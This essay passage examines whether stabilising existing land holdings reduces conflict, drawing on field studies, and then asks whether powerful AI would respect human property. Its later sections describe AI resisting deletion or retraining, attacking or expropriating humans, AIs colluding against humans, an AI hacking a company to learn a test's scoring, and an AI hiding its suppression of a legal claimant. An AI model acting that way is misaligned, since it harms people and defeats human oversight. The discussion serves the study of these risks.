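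Galiani and Schargrodsky think the legal costs are too high for families this poor. For example, a woman named Griselda lives on a plot whose title is still in her dead mother-in-law's name. She and her violent husband have separated, but they can't afford a divorce or the inheritance proceedings. They therefore can't divide or sell the plot, and he lives in a room at the back.

Within about two decades of the government settling who owned what, more than a quarter of the plots were again held by someone other than the titled owner. In sixty years someone like Eva may find that the land register still lists her grandmother. A defender of stability therefore needs more than a single decision to confirm present holdings, because people must also be able to afford to record later changes in ownership.

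*Using Registry Data to Assess Gender Differentiated Land and Credit Market Effects* attributes the growth of land sales and mortgages in Lesotho entirely to changes in law and policy, not to the government's campaign to register plots. The campaign did help women get documents for their land, but this gain may not last unless the government lowers fees and simplifies procedures. In Colombia, giving coca growers land titles initially cut the crop by 42–64%, but the effect faded within two years. It lasted longer where the state also built rural roads.

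### A resting field in Ghana

In Akwapim, in southern Ghana, a farmer's most important investment in a field is leaving it fallow. After about two years of maize and cassava, the soil needs roughly six to eight years of rest. A paramount chief ultimately controls most of the land, and the leaders of each matrilineage (an extended family on the mother's side) decide which member may use which plot. Farmers almost never lose a field while a crop is growing on it, but they can lose one that is fallow.

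For *The Profits of Power* (Goldstein and Udry 2008), interviewers visited 60 married couples in each of four groups of villages 15 times over two years. Half the plots had been left fallow for no more than four years. About 18% of the people held a local office, such as head of a lineage or spokesman for a chief. These office-holders were more confident than others of keeping their land, less likely to lose it while it was fallow, and left it fallow for longer.

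An invented example shows how the risk of losing land can lead a farmer to rest it for less time. Suppose that two years of cultivation yield 60 units of crop after a four-year rest and 100 after a seven-year rest. Over 18 years, a farmer who is sure of keeping her field gets 180 units with short rests and 200 with long ones, so long rests are better for her. If she instead has a 10% chance of losing the field in each year it rests, she can expect a total of about 114 units with short rests and 92 with long ones before she loses it, so short rests are better.

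The office-holders might have been better farmers, so Goldstein and Udry compared different plots belonging to the same person. Office-holders rested land from their own matrilineage longer than land they had obtained in other ways, and their influence protected them mainly on matrilineage land. This is good evidence that security explains the difference in how long land was rested. The evidence on lost output is less direct. Goldstein and Udry conclude from comparisons of plots within households that farmers without power lose a large proportion of their potential output. Across the whole sample, however, average yields and profits per hectare were about the same for office-holders and everyone else.

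The Akwapim farmers had secure possession of a field while they were visibly using it, but lacked secure rights to it once they had left it fallow for a few years. A rule protecting whoever was currently working the land would have made things worse, since it would have given every farmer a reason never to stop cultivating. Hume gave up present possession as a rule for goods because it would reward theft. Another reason to reject it is that it discourages fallowing.

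Goldstein and Udry's results are also a problem for treating investment as evidence that a holding deserves protection. In *Addressing Unequal Opportunity* (2017), they point out that unequal property rights skew the returns towards people with the power to enforce their rights. If Bram seized a field and then became head of his lineage, he could leave it fallow for seven years because nobody would dare to take it, while the family he had evicted exhausted a borrowed plot. His field might be the most fertile in the district as a result.

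### Land that squatters can win in Brazil

Brazil's constitution requires landowners to put their land to use. If an owner leaves land idle, squatters can move in, apply for the right to use it after a year of productive use, and apply for title after five. INCRA, the federal land reform agency, must compensate the owner at market rates, though it often pays too little. Since 1988 it has settled over a million households. The rule responds to the injustice of the colonial government's grants of huge estates, which later became private property. Today 3% of the population still owns more than two-thirds of the arable land.

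Alston, Libecap and Mueller (1999), in *Land Reform Policies, The Sources of Violent Conflict and Implications for Deforestation*, trace violence in the Amazon to a contradiction in the law. Civil law guarantees the owner's title, but the constitution makes enforcement depend on beneficial use. In their *A model of rural conflict*, from the same year, owners use violence to improve their chances of evicting squatters, and squatters use it to make the government more likely to expropriate the farm in their favour. Both sides also have a reason to cut down trees, because cleared land counts as land in use.

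The five-year rule works like a very short limitation period, and some people use it much as Bram would. They move ahead of the frontier, clear forest, establish a legal claim and sell the land to ranchers when roads arrive. This supports the objection that protecting recent takings encourages new ones. Many other squatters are poor people on land that a rich owner was not using, which is very different from what Bram did to Ana's family.

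In *Take what you can*, Fetzer and Marden (2016) tested whether the chance of winning title causes violence over land. Land disputes led to at least 280 murders in the Brazilian Amazon between 1997 and 2010. Over the same period, the government expanded nature reserves and indigenous territories from 16% of the land to 44%. Squatters can't win title to protected land, however long they farm it. Fetzer and Marden used 209 new protected areas to compare neighbouring municipalities that shared an area but lost different shares of their land to it, for example a third in one and a sliver in the other.

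Land violence fell sharply where more land became protected. The estimated fall was so large that Fetzer and Marden could not rule out that insecure title caused practically all the local violence over land. They found no clear change in the general murder rate, fines for environmental offences or economic output, so better policing or a change in the local economy probably doesn't explain the fall. Squatters and owners also permanently cleared less forest, although loggers and short-term ranchers temporarily cleared more.

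Some of the violence seems to have moved to neighbouring municipalities. Suppose two neighbouring municipalities would each have 10 attacks without protection. Protection in the first reduces its attacks by 6, but 3 of those move to the second. The first now has 4 attacks and the second 13, so comparing the two would suggest that protection prevented 9 attacks, when it prevented 3. When Fetzer and Marden added municipalities further away to the comparison, the estimated effect fell by half. In the published abstract, they accept that settling title in one place might increase conflict where squatters can still win it.

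The figures on attacks come from a church organisation that collects reports from local newspapers and parishes, so they miss some attacks. But neighbouring municipalities tend to share newspapers and church groups, so differences in reporting are less likely to explain the result.

Fear of squatters affects farms that nobody invades. Alston and Mueller (2010) found in *Property Rights, Land Conflict and Tenancy in Brazil* that land conflict makes landowners less likely to have tenants. An owner may see nearby conflict as a sign that his own farm is at risk. Alston and Mueller conclude that farming becomes less efficient and that people who could have rented a plot remain landless, so the insecurity of rich owners also harms the poor.

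This evidence strongly supports the claim that people fight less when the law settles who can hold what, but it gives much weaker support for letting present possessors keep what they have. People stopped fighting over land in nature reserves because nobody could win it any more. A reserve does not protect any farmer's possession, and the government usually buys out private owners inside it.

### What happens when governments correct old holdings

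All these researchers compare secure holdings with insecure ones, but a judge in Eva's case has to choose between leaving an unjust holding alone and correcting it through the courts. Surveys of the field also tend to leave that choice out. *Property Rights and Productivity of Resource*, which reviews work from the decade after 2010, concentrates on changes in property rights that came from outside and does not deal with how the rights arose. A proper test would need two similar valleys with a history of evictions. In one, the government would confirm every present holder. In the other, it would give families like Eva's ten years to bring their claims and compensate whoever lost. Researchers would then have to measure violence and building in both valleys for a generation.

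The indigenous territories in Fetzer and Marden's data are the closest case to the second valley. After an anthropological survey and a presidential decree, an indigenous people gets exclusive rights to use land it has historically held, and outsiders' claims lapse. This reopens the question of how holdings began, which the stability argument warns against. Yet when Fetzer and Marden looked at indigenous territories and nature reserves separately, they found that both had a similar effect on land violence.

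Landowners have sometimes blocked or delayed indigenous territories, which weakens the comparison, because the territories that the government completed may be the ones that fewer people were prepared to fight over. Violence may also have moved elsewhere, as it seems to have done around protected land generally. Still, the result counts against the idea that recognising an old claim must lead to more fighting than ignoring it.

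Peru's military government expropriated estates between 1969 and 1980 and gave many of them to the people who worked on them. In *Land Reform and Civil Conflict*, Albertus (2020) compared districts at the core of the reform zones with similar districts nearby where the government had taken less land. The districts with more reform had fewer killings during the internal war of 1980 to 2000. He suggests that reform gave villagers more to lose by supporting armed groups, left them better organised to deter violence and drew support away from the Marxist left.

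Albertus counted killings from 1980 onwards, so his figures leave out any violence during the reform itself. The government was also redistributing estates, and did not generally look for the heirs of people who had lost a particular field. His results are therefore better evidence on whether taking land from large owners leads to lasting disorder than on whether Eva should win. They are hard to reconcile with premise 3 of the stability argument, at least as a general rule.

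Brazil and Peru both took land from large owners but chose it differently. In Brazil an invasion can start the process, so squatters gain by invading and owners gain by driving them out. In Peru the government proceeded zone by zone. Two countries are weak evidence, but the way a government chooses which land to take may affect violence more than its willingness to reopen old holdings does. Eva's lawsuit is closer to the Peruvian method, since damaging Dov's property would not help her case.

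An experiment in Liberia suggests that people can also settle disputes more peacefully without anyone first deciding that the possessor should win. Blattman, Hartman and Blair (2014), in *How to Promote Order and Property Rights under Weak Rule of Law?*, studied a campaign that taught people to negotiate and mediate. The organisers offered the training in 86 of 246 towns, chosen at random, and reached about 15% of adults in those 86. A year later, people in these towns had resolved more of their land disputes and used less violence than people in the other towns. They had also punished more people outside the law, and may have had more peaceful disagreements.

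Violent disputes were still down after three years. Residents with political connections felt more secure on their land than before, but those with few connections felt less secure. As in Akwapim, a town could become calmer without its weaker residents becoming surer of keeping what they had, so a count of violent disputes doesn't show whether those residents feel secure.

Evidence from Chile bears on what Dov would lose if the court returned the field. Between 1979 and 1985 the government gave deeds to slum families, some for homes on the land where they already lived and others for homes elsewhere. Rojas-Ampuero and Carrera (2025), in *Sent Away*, followed the children into adulthood. Although both groups received deeds, children whose families had to move earned less in formal jobs than those whose families stayed, and the loss was largest for those under six at the time.

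The average loss depended on how far families had moved, the size of their new neighbourhood and the value of their new home. If Dov had young children and could only afford a house in a distant town, the move might harm them for life. The Chilean results give little reason to expect harm on that scale if he could buy a similar house in the same village with compensation from whoever was responsible for the eviction.

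## Can an AI's respect for holdings rest on stability alone?

Everyone in the disputes so far, from Bram to the State of New York, had neighbours or rivals who could make trouble for them. Some economists and lawyers have asked what would happen to human property if AI systems grew so capable that no human could make trouble for them. Several are hopeful, for reasons close to Hume's. They think even a very capable AI could gain more from a settled order, in which people keep what they hold, than from seizing things.

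### Robots to retire with

In *Prefer Law to Values*, the economist Robin Hanson reports that when he asked his students what sort of robots they would like in the future, most seemed to want weak, stupid ones that were easy to kill. He thinks this is a mistake. Someone who had to emigrate would look for a country where he could trade and where the law kept thieves in check, not one full of sickly people, and he wouldn't care much about the natives' other opinions.

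Hanson would choose robots in the same way. While robots were roughly as capable as humans, they would make good business partners. Once robots were far more capable, humans would be like pensioners with savings but no skills to sell, and would mainly need the robots to respect their property. He thinks humans could live comfortably for a long time if the robots kept the peace with them under the same law they used among themselves.

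This explains why humans should want law-abiding robots, but not why the robots would stay that way. Hanson gives a reason in *Chalmers Reply #2*, where he recommends that people enforce retirement and inheritance contracts strictly and consistently until the practice is deeply entrenched. Later generations would then hesitate to break these contracts, fearing that other contracts would break down too. He concedes that this might not always work, but thinks it is far easier than proving that an AI and all its successors will have good values.

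One reader of the two posts objected that engineers who can make robots obey the law can presumably give them other good values too. Another feared that a single system would take all the power, and thought law might restrain AIs only if many of them competed with each other. A third imagined 100 trillion AIs outvoting 10 billion humans to remove oxygen from the atmosphere because it corrodes metal. The AIs would supply oxygen to everyone then alive, but people born later would have to buy it. No one would break a law or lose a house, but a house would be of little use to people who couldn't afford oxygen. Hanson's law would therefore have to limit what legislators can do, as well as forbid theft.

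His argument also gives AIs a reason to follow whatever property law they find, whether it favours Dov or Eva.

### Property for the machines

In *AI Rights for Human Safety*, Salib and Goldstein (2026) argue that humans would be safer if AIs could own property, make contracts and sue for damage, as corporations can. Their argument relies on how an AI that pursues its own goals would behave under different laws, not on AIs having feelings.

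Under present law an AI belongs to a company, which may delete or retrain it. An AI whose goals differ from the company's therefore gains by resisting, and humans gain by shutting it down first. Salib and Goldstein give the two sides these payoffs:

| | Humans attack | Humans leave the AI alone |
|---|---|---|
| The AI attacks | 1,000 each | AI 5,000, humans 0 |
| The AI leaves humans alone | AI 0, humans 5,000 | 3,000 each |

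Each side does better by attacking, whatever the other does, although both would prefer the 3,000 each gets if neither attacks to the 1,000 each gets if both do. Threatening the AI with punishment doesn't help, because it already expects humans to destroy it.

Whether a law against deleting AIs would solve the problem depends on the payoffs. Suppose humans may still make an AI work for them but must treat it well enough that it gets 1,500, which leaves them 3,500. The AI prefers 1,500 to the 1,000 it would get in a war, and humans prefer 3,500 to the 3,000 they would get by leaving it alone. But if a successful surprise attack were worth 3,999 instead of 5,000, humans would have to give up at least 1,000 to satisfy the AI. That would leave them at most 2,999, which is less than they would get by leaving it alone. The AI might also doubt that humans would keep a promise to give up so much.

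Salib and Goldstein think trade works better because both sides gain from it. For example, an AI might design a vaccine in return for computing time. Courts can enforce a contract for one vaccine, but a contract not to go to war would be worthless because a war might leave no court to enforce it. If each exchange gives each side a payoff of 3, after 1,667 exchanges each has earned more than the 5,000 it could have gained by a surprise attack. They also cite evidence about people, including a finding that Indian cities where Hindus and Muslims have long traded have less religious conflict today.

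Salib and Goldstein's calculation leaves out discounting, the lower value that most people and firms put on later gains. They say in a footnote that including it would generally just require more exchanges. That isn't quite right, because at a constant discount rate even an endless series of gains has a limited value. If each exchange counts for 5% less than the one before, 3 per exchange for ever is worth only 57, counting from the next exchange. Trade is worth more than a prize of 5,000 only if the discount is less than about 0.06% per exchange. That is possible if exchanges are frequent. An AI that discounts by 5% a year would need about 86 exchanges a year, and they imagine billions of contracts.

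Even then, peace isn't certain. If the AI expects humans to attack, it gets 1,000 by attacking and nothing by waiting, so it attacks. Salib and Goldstein accept this, and think that granting AIs property rights would help by showing them that humans intend to trade.

### What losing must cost

In the hawk-dove game, an intruder that would win half its fights yields to the possessor if it would lose more by defeat than it would gain by victory. Deterring a stronger intruder takes a larger loss. Suppose the intruder wins with probability p, gains V if it wins and loses C if it is defeated. Its expected gain from attacking is pV - (1 - p)C, and it gains nothing by leaving the possessor alone, so it holds back only if C is greater than pV/(1 - p).

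| Chance of winning | To deter an attack, losing must cost more than |
|---|---|
| 50% | the value of the prize |
| 75% | 3 times the prize |
| 90% | 9 times the prize |
| 95% | 19 times the prize |
| 99% | 99 times the prize |

Hanson originally relied on this kind of deterrence. When someone in an email discussion asked why a malicious AI would care about breaking the law, Hanson (1996) replied in *Re: Thinking about the future* that in the worst case "we would hunt it down and kill it", and its kin as well if that threat was not enough. This might deter an AI that humans can catch. But an AI with copies on computers around the world loses little when humans find one of them, and a threat against all the copies is credible only if humans can reach them. An AI that steals without anyone noticing, like Hume's sensible knave, doesn't risk C.

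Humans could also make the prize less valuable. Salib and Goldstein mention retreating armies that burn their own crops, and suggest that humans might build a system that would destroy whatever a victorious AI wanted. If any war the AI won would destroy half the prize, an AI with a 95% chance of winning would hold back if its losses in defeat exceeded 9.5 times the prize's original value, instead of 19 times. Humans would then live beside a system built to destroy their own property, which would itself put their holdings at risk.

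When war is destructive, both sides have reason to settle, but the settlement may not leave people with what they have. In one of Salib and Goldstein's examples, war would destroy 20% of all resources and each side has an even chance of winning. Each can expect 40% from a war, so both prefer any peaceful division that gives each more than that. If the AI's chance of winning rises to 95%, it can expect 76% from a war and humans can expect 4%. They can still agree on peace, but only if humans end up with between 4% and 24%. Humans who held half of all resources would have to give up more than half of their share.

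Buchanan's theory implies the same thing, since he expects people to renegotiate as their relative strength changes. The losses from war therefore give an AI a reason to avoid violence, but not necessarily to leave existing holdings alone.

### What trade must be worth

Suppose an AI values a gain next year at 95% of the same gain today (a discount factor of 0.95). If trading with humans brings it 1 a year forever, starting next year, that trade is worth 0.95 + 0.95² + 0.95³ + … = 19 today. The AI does better to keep trading unless it can seize something worth more than 19 and keep it. If trade brings only 0.2 a year, it is worth 3.8, and the AI gains by seizing anything worth more than that.

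The discount factor also depends on how long the AI expects to be able to trade. If there is a 50% chance each year that its owner will delete it, the factor can't be above 0.5, and a gain of 1 a year starting next year is worth at most 1 today. This supports Salib and Goldstein's view that an AI with nothing secure of its own has little reason to respect what others have.

Salib and Goldstein use the economic idea of comparative advantage to argue that humans could still have something to sell to an AI that does everything better than they do. Alice, a tax lawyer who earns $1,000 an hour, could file her own tax return in half an hour. She pays Betty $300 to do it because she can earn $500 in that time. Similarly, an AI that wanted only to discover prime numbers might hire people to look after its computers and give them vaccine formulas in return, so that it could spend all its computing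 power on primes.

This works if the AI is short of something that people don't need, such as specialised chips. If it is short of energy, Salib and Goldstein accept that it would do better to take the power supply and let humans "starve in the dark". They hope that a very capable AI would overcome an energy shortage by building fusion reactors. But comparative advantage shows only that some trade with people is worthwhile, not that it is worth more to the AI than the land they live on. An AI might gain 1 unit a year by employing Dov and 100 units by covering his village in solar panels.

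Humans cannot always tell what an AI would want to steal. An AI taking a test, for example, might break into a company's computers only to find out how the test was scored, which the company would probably not have expected anyone to want.

A large loss from a failed attack can make up for a low return from trade, and vice versa. Suppose the prize is worth 100 and the AI has a 95% chance of winning. If it would lose 100 by failing, an attack is worth 90 on average, and trade must bring about 4.7 a year to be worth more. If it would lose 1,000, an attack is worth 45, and trade needs to bring only about 2.4 a year.

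If losing would not harm the AI and it gains nothing from trade, stability gives it no reason to respect anyone's holdings. That includes the holdings of a farmer whose ancestors cleared empty land as well as Bram's. Humans would then be like Hume's weak creatures, who keep their possessions only by permission.

Salib and Goldstein accept that an arbitrarily powerful AI would have no reason to cooperate, though they think it would have to be extremely powerful before this was true. They admit that property rights could help an AI become that powerful, because it could spend its earnings on becoming stronger. They would therefore recognise its property only as long as it didn't use its wealth to increase its ability to harm humans. Humans could easily enforce this condition while they were strong, but would find it hard to do so once the AI had successfully broken it.

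### When old wrongs are easy to trace

Suppose an AI wants to keep the peace because it would lose from war and benefit from trade. It might still have to decide what to do about particular holdings, for example if a government asked it to run the land registry. The usual reasons for leaving old holdings alone depend partly on human limitations that the AI may not share.

Hume justified title by long possession partly because the facts of first possession become obscure. Searching the archives for one old eviction might cost 5,000, so nobody does it over a field worth 3,000. An AI that could read every surviving deed, letter and court record might do it for 5. Ignorance of how a holding began would then be a reason to respect it only where the records have been lost.

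Easier research could also make it more practical to respect whoever held a thing first. In the hawk-dove game, a rule based on first possession fails when both sides are sure they were there first, like the two butterflies on one hilltop. If Dov's and Eva's families both trusted the AI's account of year 0, they could disagree only about what should follow from it. Buyers would also benefit. If an AI had checked the field's history in year 8, Cleo would have learned about the eviction before she paid Bram.

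But if tracing old wrongs became easy, everyone could do it at once, and a million lawsuits would unsettle people far more than Eva's. The results would also favour families whose ancestors kept written records, while people whose grandparents farmed by custom might find no trace of their claims. And because a thorough search would turn up some defect in almost every title, an AI that wanted a particular field, or worked for someone who did, could investigate only that field and present the seizure as justice. This danger gives even people with strong historical claims a reason to want limits on who may reopen a title.

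### When transfers are easy to arrange

Hume protected usurpers more than thieves because removing a ruler usually causes bloodshed, whereas returning goods is easy. An AI might make many more transfers easy. It could find Dov a similar house in the same village, move him after the harvest and arrange for the government to repay what he had spent on the field. Suppose returning the field is worth 40 to Eva, while the disruption would normally do 60 worth of harm to Dov and his neighbours. On the stability argument, the judge should leave the field with Dov. If good planning reduced the harm to 10, the same argument would favour returning it to Eva.

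An AI could keep the peace just as well by keeping Eva from ever reaching a court. It might read her messages, lose her paperwork, and find her cousins jobs in a distant city. Nobody would fight, and Dov's neighbours would keep repairing their roofs.

A defender of stability can object that people who live under such a system are too afraid to plan. This is true if they know what is happening to them, but a capable AI might hide it. In the calmer Liberian towns, too, peace hid some people's insecurity. To condemn the AI's conduct when the hiding succeeds, one has to say that Eva was entitled to a hearing, whether or not refusing her one would have caused trouble.

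Easy research and easy transfers would change what an AI has reason to do about Dov's field without making it less interested in peace. If Eva's evidence is clear and Dov can move without much harm, the stability argument no longer protects him much. He may still have a claim on other grounds, such as the attachment that Waldron thinks can supersede an old injustice.

### An AI that might be wrong

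An AI that believes it could win a fight, or that it knows who owns a field, may be mistaken. Suppose it puts its chance of winning at 99%, but allows a 10% chance that it has misjudged and the true figure is 50%. Its overall chance of winning is then about 94%, and the prospect of losing will deter it if losing is about 16 times as bad as the prize is good, instead of 99 times. A little self-doubt therefore makes threats much more effective, though it would not deter an AI that could lose without suffering for it.

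Doubt is a better reason than stability for an AI to be cautious about old wrongs. A human judge who misreads a deed harms one family, but an AI that misreads a certain kind of deed may repeat the mistake in every village where people use it. So it should hesitate to act on its own findings, particularly when nobody can undo the result, such as the demolition of Dov's house.

An AI that is unsure who rightfully owns a field has a reason not to interfere, but this isn't really a reason of stability. A surgeon who is unsure of a diagnosis has the same reason not to operate, although nobody's property is at stake. The reason becomes weaker as the AI becomes more accurate, and it doesn't always favour the possessor. If Dov were about to sell the field to a quarry, an uncertain AI would have reason to ask a court to stop the sale until someone had examined Eva's documents.

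### Many AIs and the fear of being next

The argument from precedent depends more directly on stability. Hanson states it briefly, and *Might law save us from uncaring AI* develops it further. Law lasts because most of the powerful have committed to defending whoever comes under attack. Anyone who wants to rob a minority must therefore win over a majority before one of the people approached reports the plan. If the robbers succeed, they then live in a society where robbing a minority has worked once, and any of them could be the next victim.

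Suppose 100 equally strong AIs each hold property worth 100, and humans hold 500 between them. If the AIs rob the humans and share the proceeds equally, each gains 5. If the robbery also raises each AI's risk of later losing its own 100 by more than 5 percentage points, the AIs lose more than they gain on average. Humans don't need to be strong for this reasoning to hold, as long as the AIs are wary of one another.

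The argument from stability fails if one AI is stronger than all the others together, since it can take the 500 and has nobody to fear. It may also fail if many AIs are copies of the same system and act as one. Salib and Goldstein share this worry and would deny AIs a right to reproduce. The argument also fails if the AIs can treat humans as an exception. *Might law save us from uncaring AI* warns that where there is an obvious dividing line, robbing the people on one side of it may look like a special case. If robbing humans raised each AI's own risk by only 1 point, each AI would gain 5 and lose 1.

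People have drawn such lines before. The United States abolished slavery without paying most slave owners, and Americans went on respecting each other's farms and shops. That exception was just, but it shows that a society can cancel one kind of holding while still respecting the rest. *Might law save us from uncaring AI* therefore recommends a wide variety of AIs, some of them partly human, and the same law for all. Salib and Goldstein's proposal conflicts with this, because it gives AIs property and contract rights but withholds other rights that humans have. These restrictions may well make AIs less dangerous, but they also draw a line between AIs and humans that AIs might one day use to decide whose holdings to respect.

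The argument from the fear of being next also depends on who suffers when confidence collapses. Salib and Goldstein quote the historian Pieter Emmer on the Portuguese Inquisition, which confiscated the property of rich merchants it suspected of secretly being Jews. Foreign merchants became reluctant to deal with the Portuguese because they couldn't collect a debt from someone in the Inquisition's prisons. Confiscation spread insecurity, as the argument would lead us to expect, but the losses fell on merchants, while the Inquisition used the confiscated property to find more victims.

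A small risk of expropriation can add up over many generations. In his book *The Age of Em*, Hanson imagines a world run by "ems", computer emulations of human brains, and calls it a reasonable hope that they would leave ordinary humans their property if both relied on the same legal and financial systems. The economist Bryan Caplan objected in *The Age of Em: Reply to Robin* that ems would experience thousands of years in one human year. If each generation of ems had a 0.5% chance of expropriating humans, the chance over one human year would be about 40%. Hanson answered that he had offered a hope, not a guarantee.

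Caplan's figure assumes that the risk is the same in every generation. Hanson could say, as Hume does of governments, that a practice becomes more secure with age. If the risk fell by 10% with each generation, the total risk would never exceed about 5%. Nobody knows which assumption is closer to the truth, and the risk could also rise as the ems' memory of being human faded.

Some defenders of human property add that every AI will eventually become outdated. A new system that robs outdated ones helps create a custom under which newer systems will rob it. This gives an AI a good reason to respect holdings if it expects to still own something when it is overtaken. An AI that expects to keep improving itself, or to spend everything before its replacement arrives, has less to fear from the custom.

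### Predictable rules

If an AI respected holdings only after its own investigation, Dov couldn't know whether to mend his roof until the AI had finished, and other AIs might investigate and reach different answers. If instead every AI left alone whatever someone else was using or had title to, people could make plans without knowing anything about the AIs' goals.

Some AI safety researchers have the related idea of building AIs that respect boundaries. Observers can often see a boundary, such as a locked door, but they have to infer people's wants from their behavior. An electrician may repair your wiring if you let him in, but he shouldn't sneak into your living room to unplug a heater, even if that would prevent an electrical fault. Similarly, an AI that kept to its assigned work would be safer than one that did whatever it thought best for you.

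Respecting visible boundaries is a good rule for electricians, whose customers usually live in their own houses. But Dov's fence is as easy to see as Ana's was, and an AI that respected every visible boundary would have respected Bram's from the day after the eviction. Avoiding this requires specifying whose boundaries count, which brings back questions about title.

Predictability is certainly a reason based on stability, but it doesn't settle which rule to choose, just as it doesn't settle the choice between the opposite Italian and American rules about stolen paintings. AIs that always helped people with good documents recover land taken by force would also be predictable, once everyone knew they did this.

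### Leaving claims to the courts

An AI that finds proof of the eviction could give it to Eva and the court, and leave the fence where it is. Eva would get her hearing, Dov could answer her, and the court could correct any mistakes the AI had made. Locke similarly recommended that the robbed householder's son appeal to the law.

*Law-Following AI* proposes that developers design AI agents to obey human laws, so that their widespread use doesn't endanger life, liberty or the rule of law. An AI that reliably obeyed the law would respect Dov's possession until a court ruled against him, even if it could take the field without losing anything and had nothing to gain from trading with him. It would also help carry out a judgment in Eva's favour. The design would therefore protect humans when the losses from fighting and the gains from trade no longer give an AI reason to respect their holdings.

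People could choose this design for the sake of stability. But stability could not be the AI's only reason for obeying the law, because an AI that obeyed only for its own security or profit would stop when obedience no longer served either. Parents similarly teach children not to steal partly because theft causes trouble, but hope to raise adults who wouldn't steal even where it caused none. One of Hanson's readers had this in mind when he asked why engineers who could instil obedience to the law would stop there.

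Obedience also leaves humans responsible for the law. If a legislature confirms a conqueror's deeds, a law-abiding AI will help enforce them, much as Kant says subjects must obey a government that a revolution has put in power. The AI could tell the legislature that the deeds rest on theft, and it could decline to forge evidence or threaten claimants. But if it returned the fields itself, nobody else could rely on the law either.

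An AI can defer to courts only if it doesn't control them. Salib and Goldstein point out that neither humans nor AIs can credibly promise not to capture or destroy the institutions that enforce their contracts. If AIs drafted the statutes, searched the archives and advised the judges, Eva would have a hearing in name, but the same system might have found her documents, argued for Dov and written the judgment.
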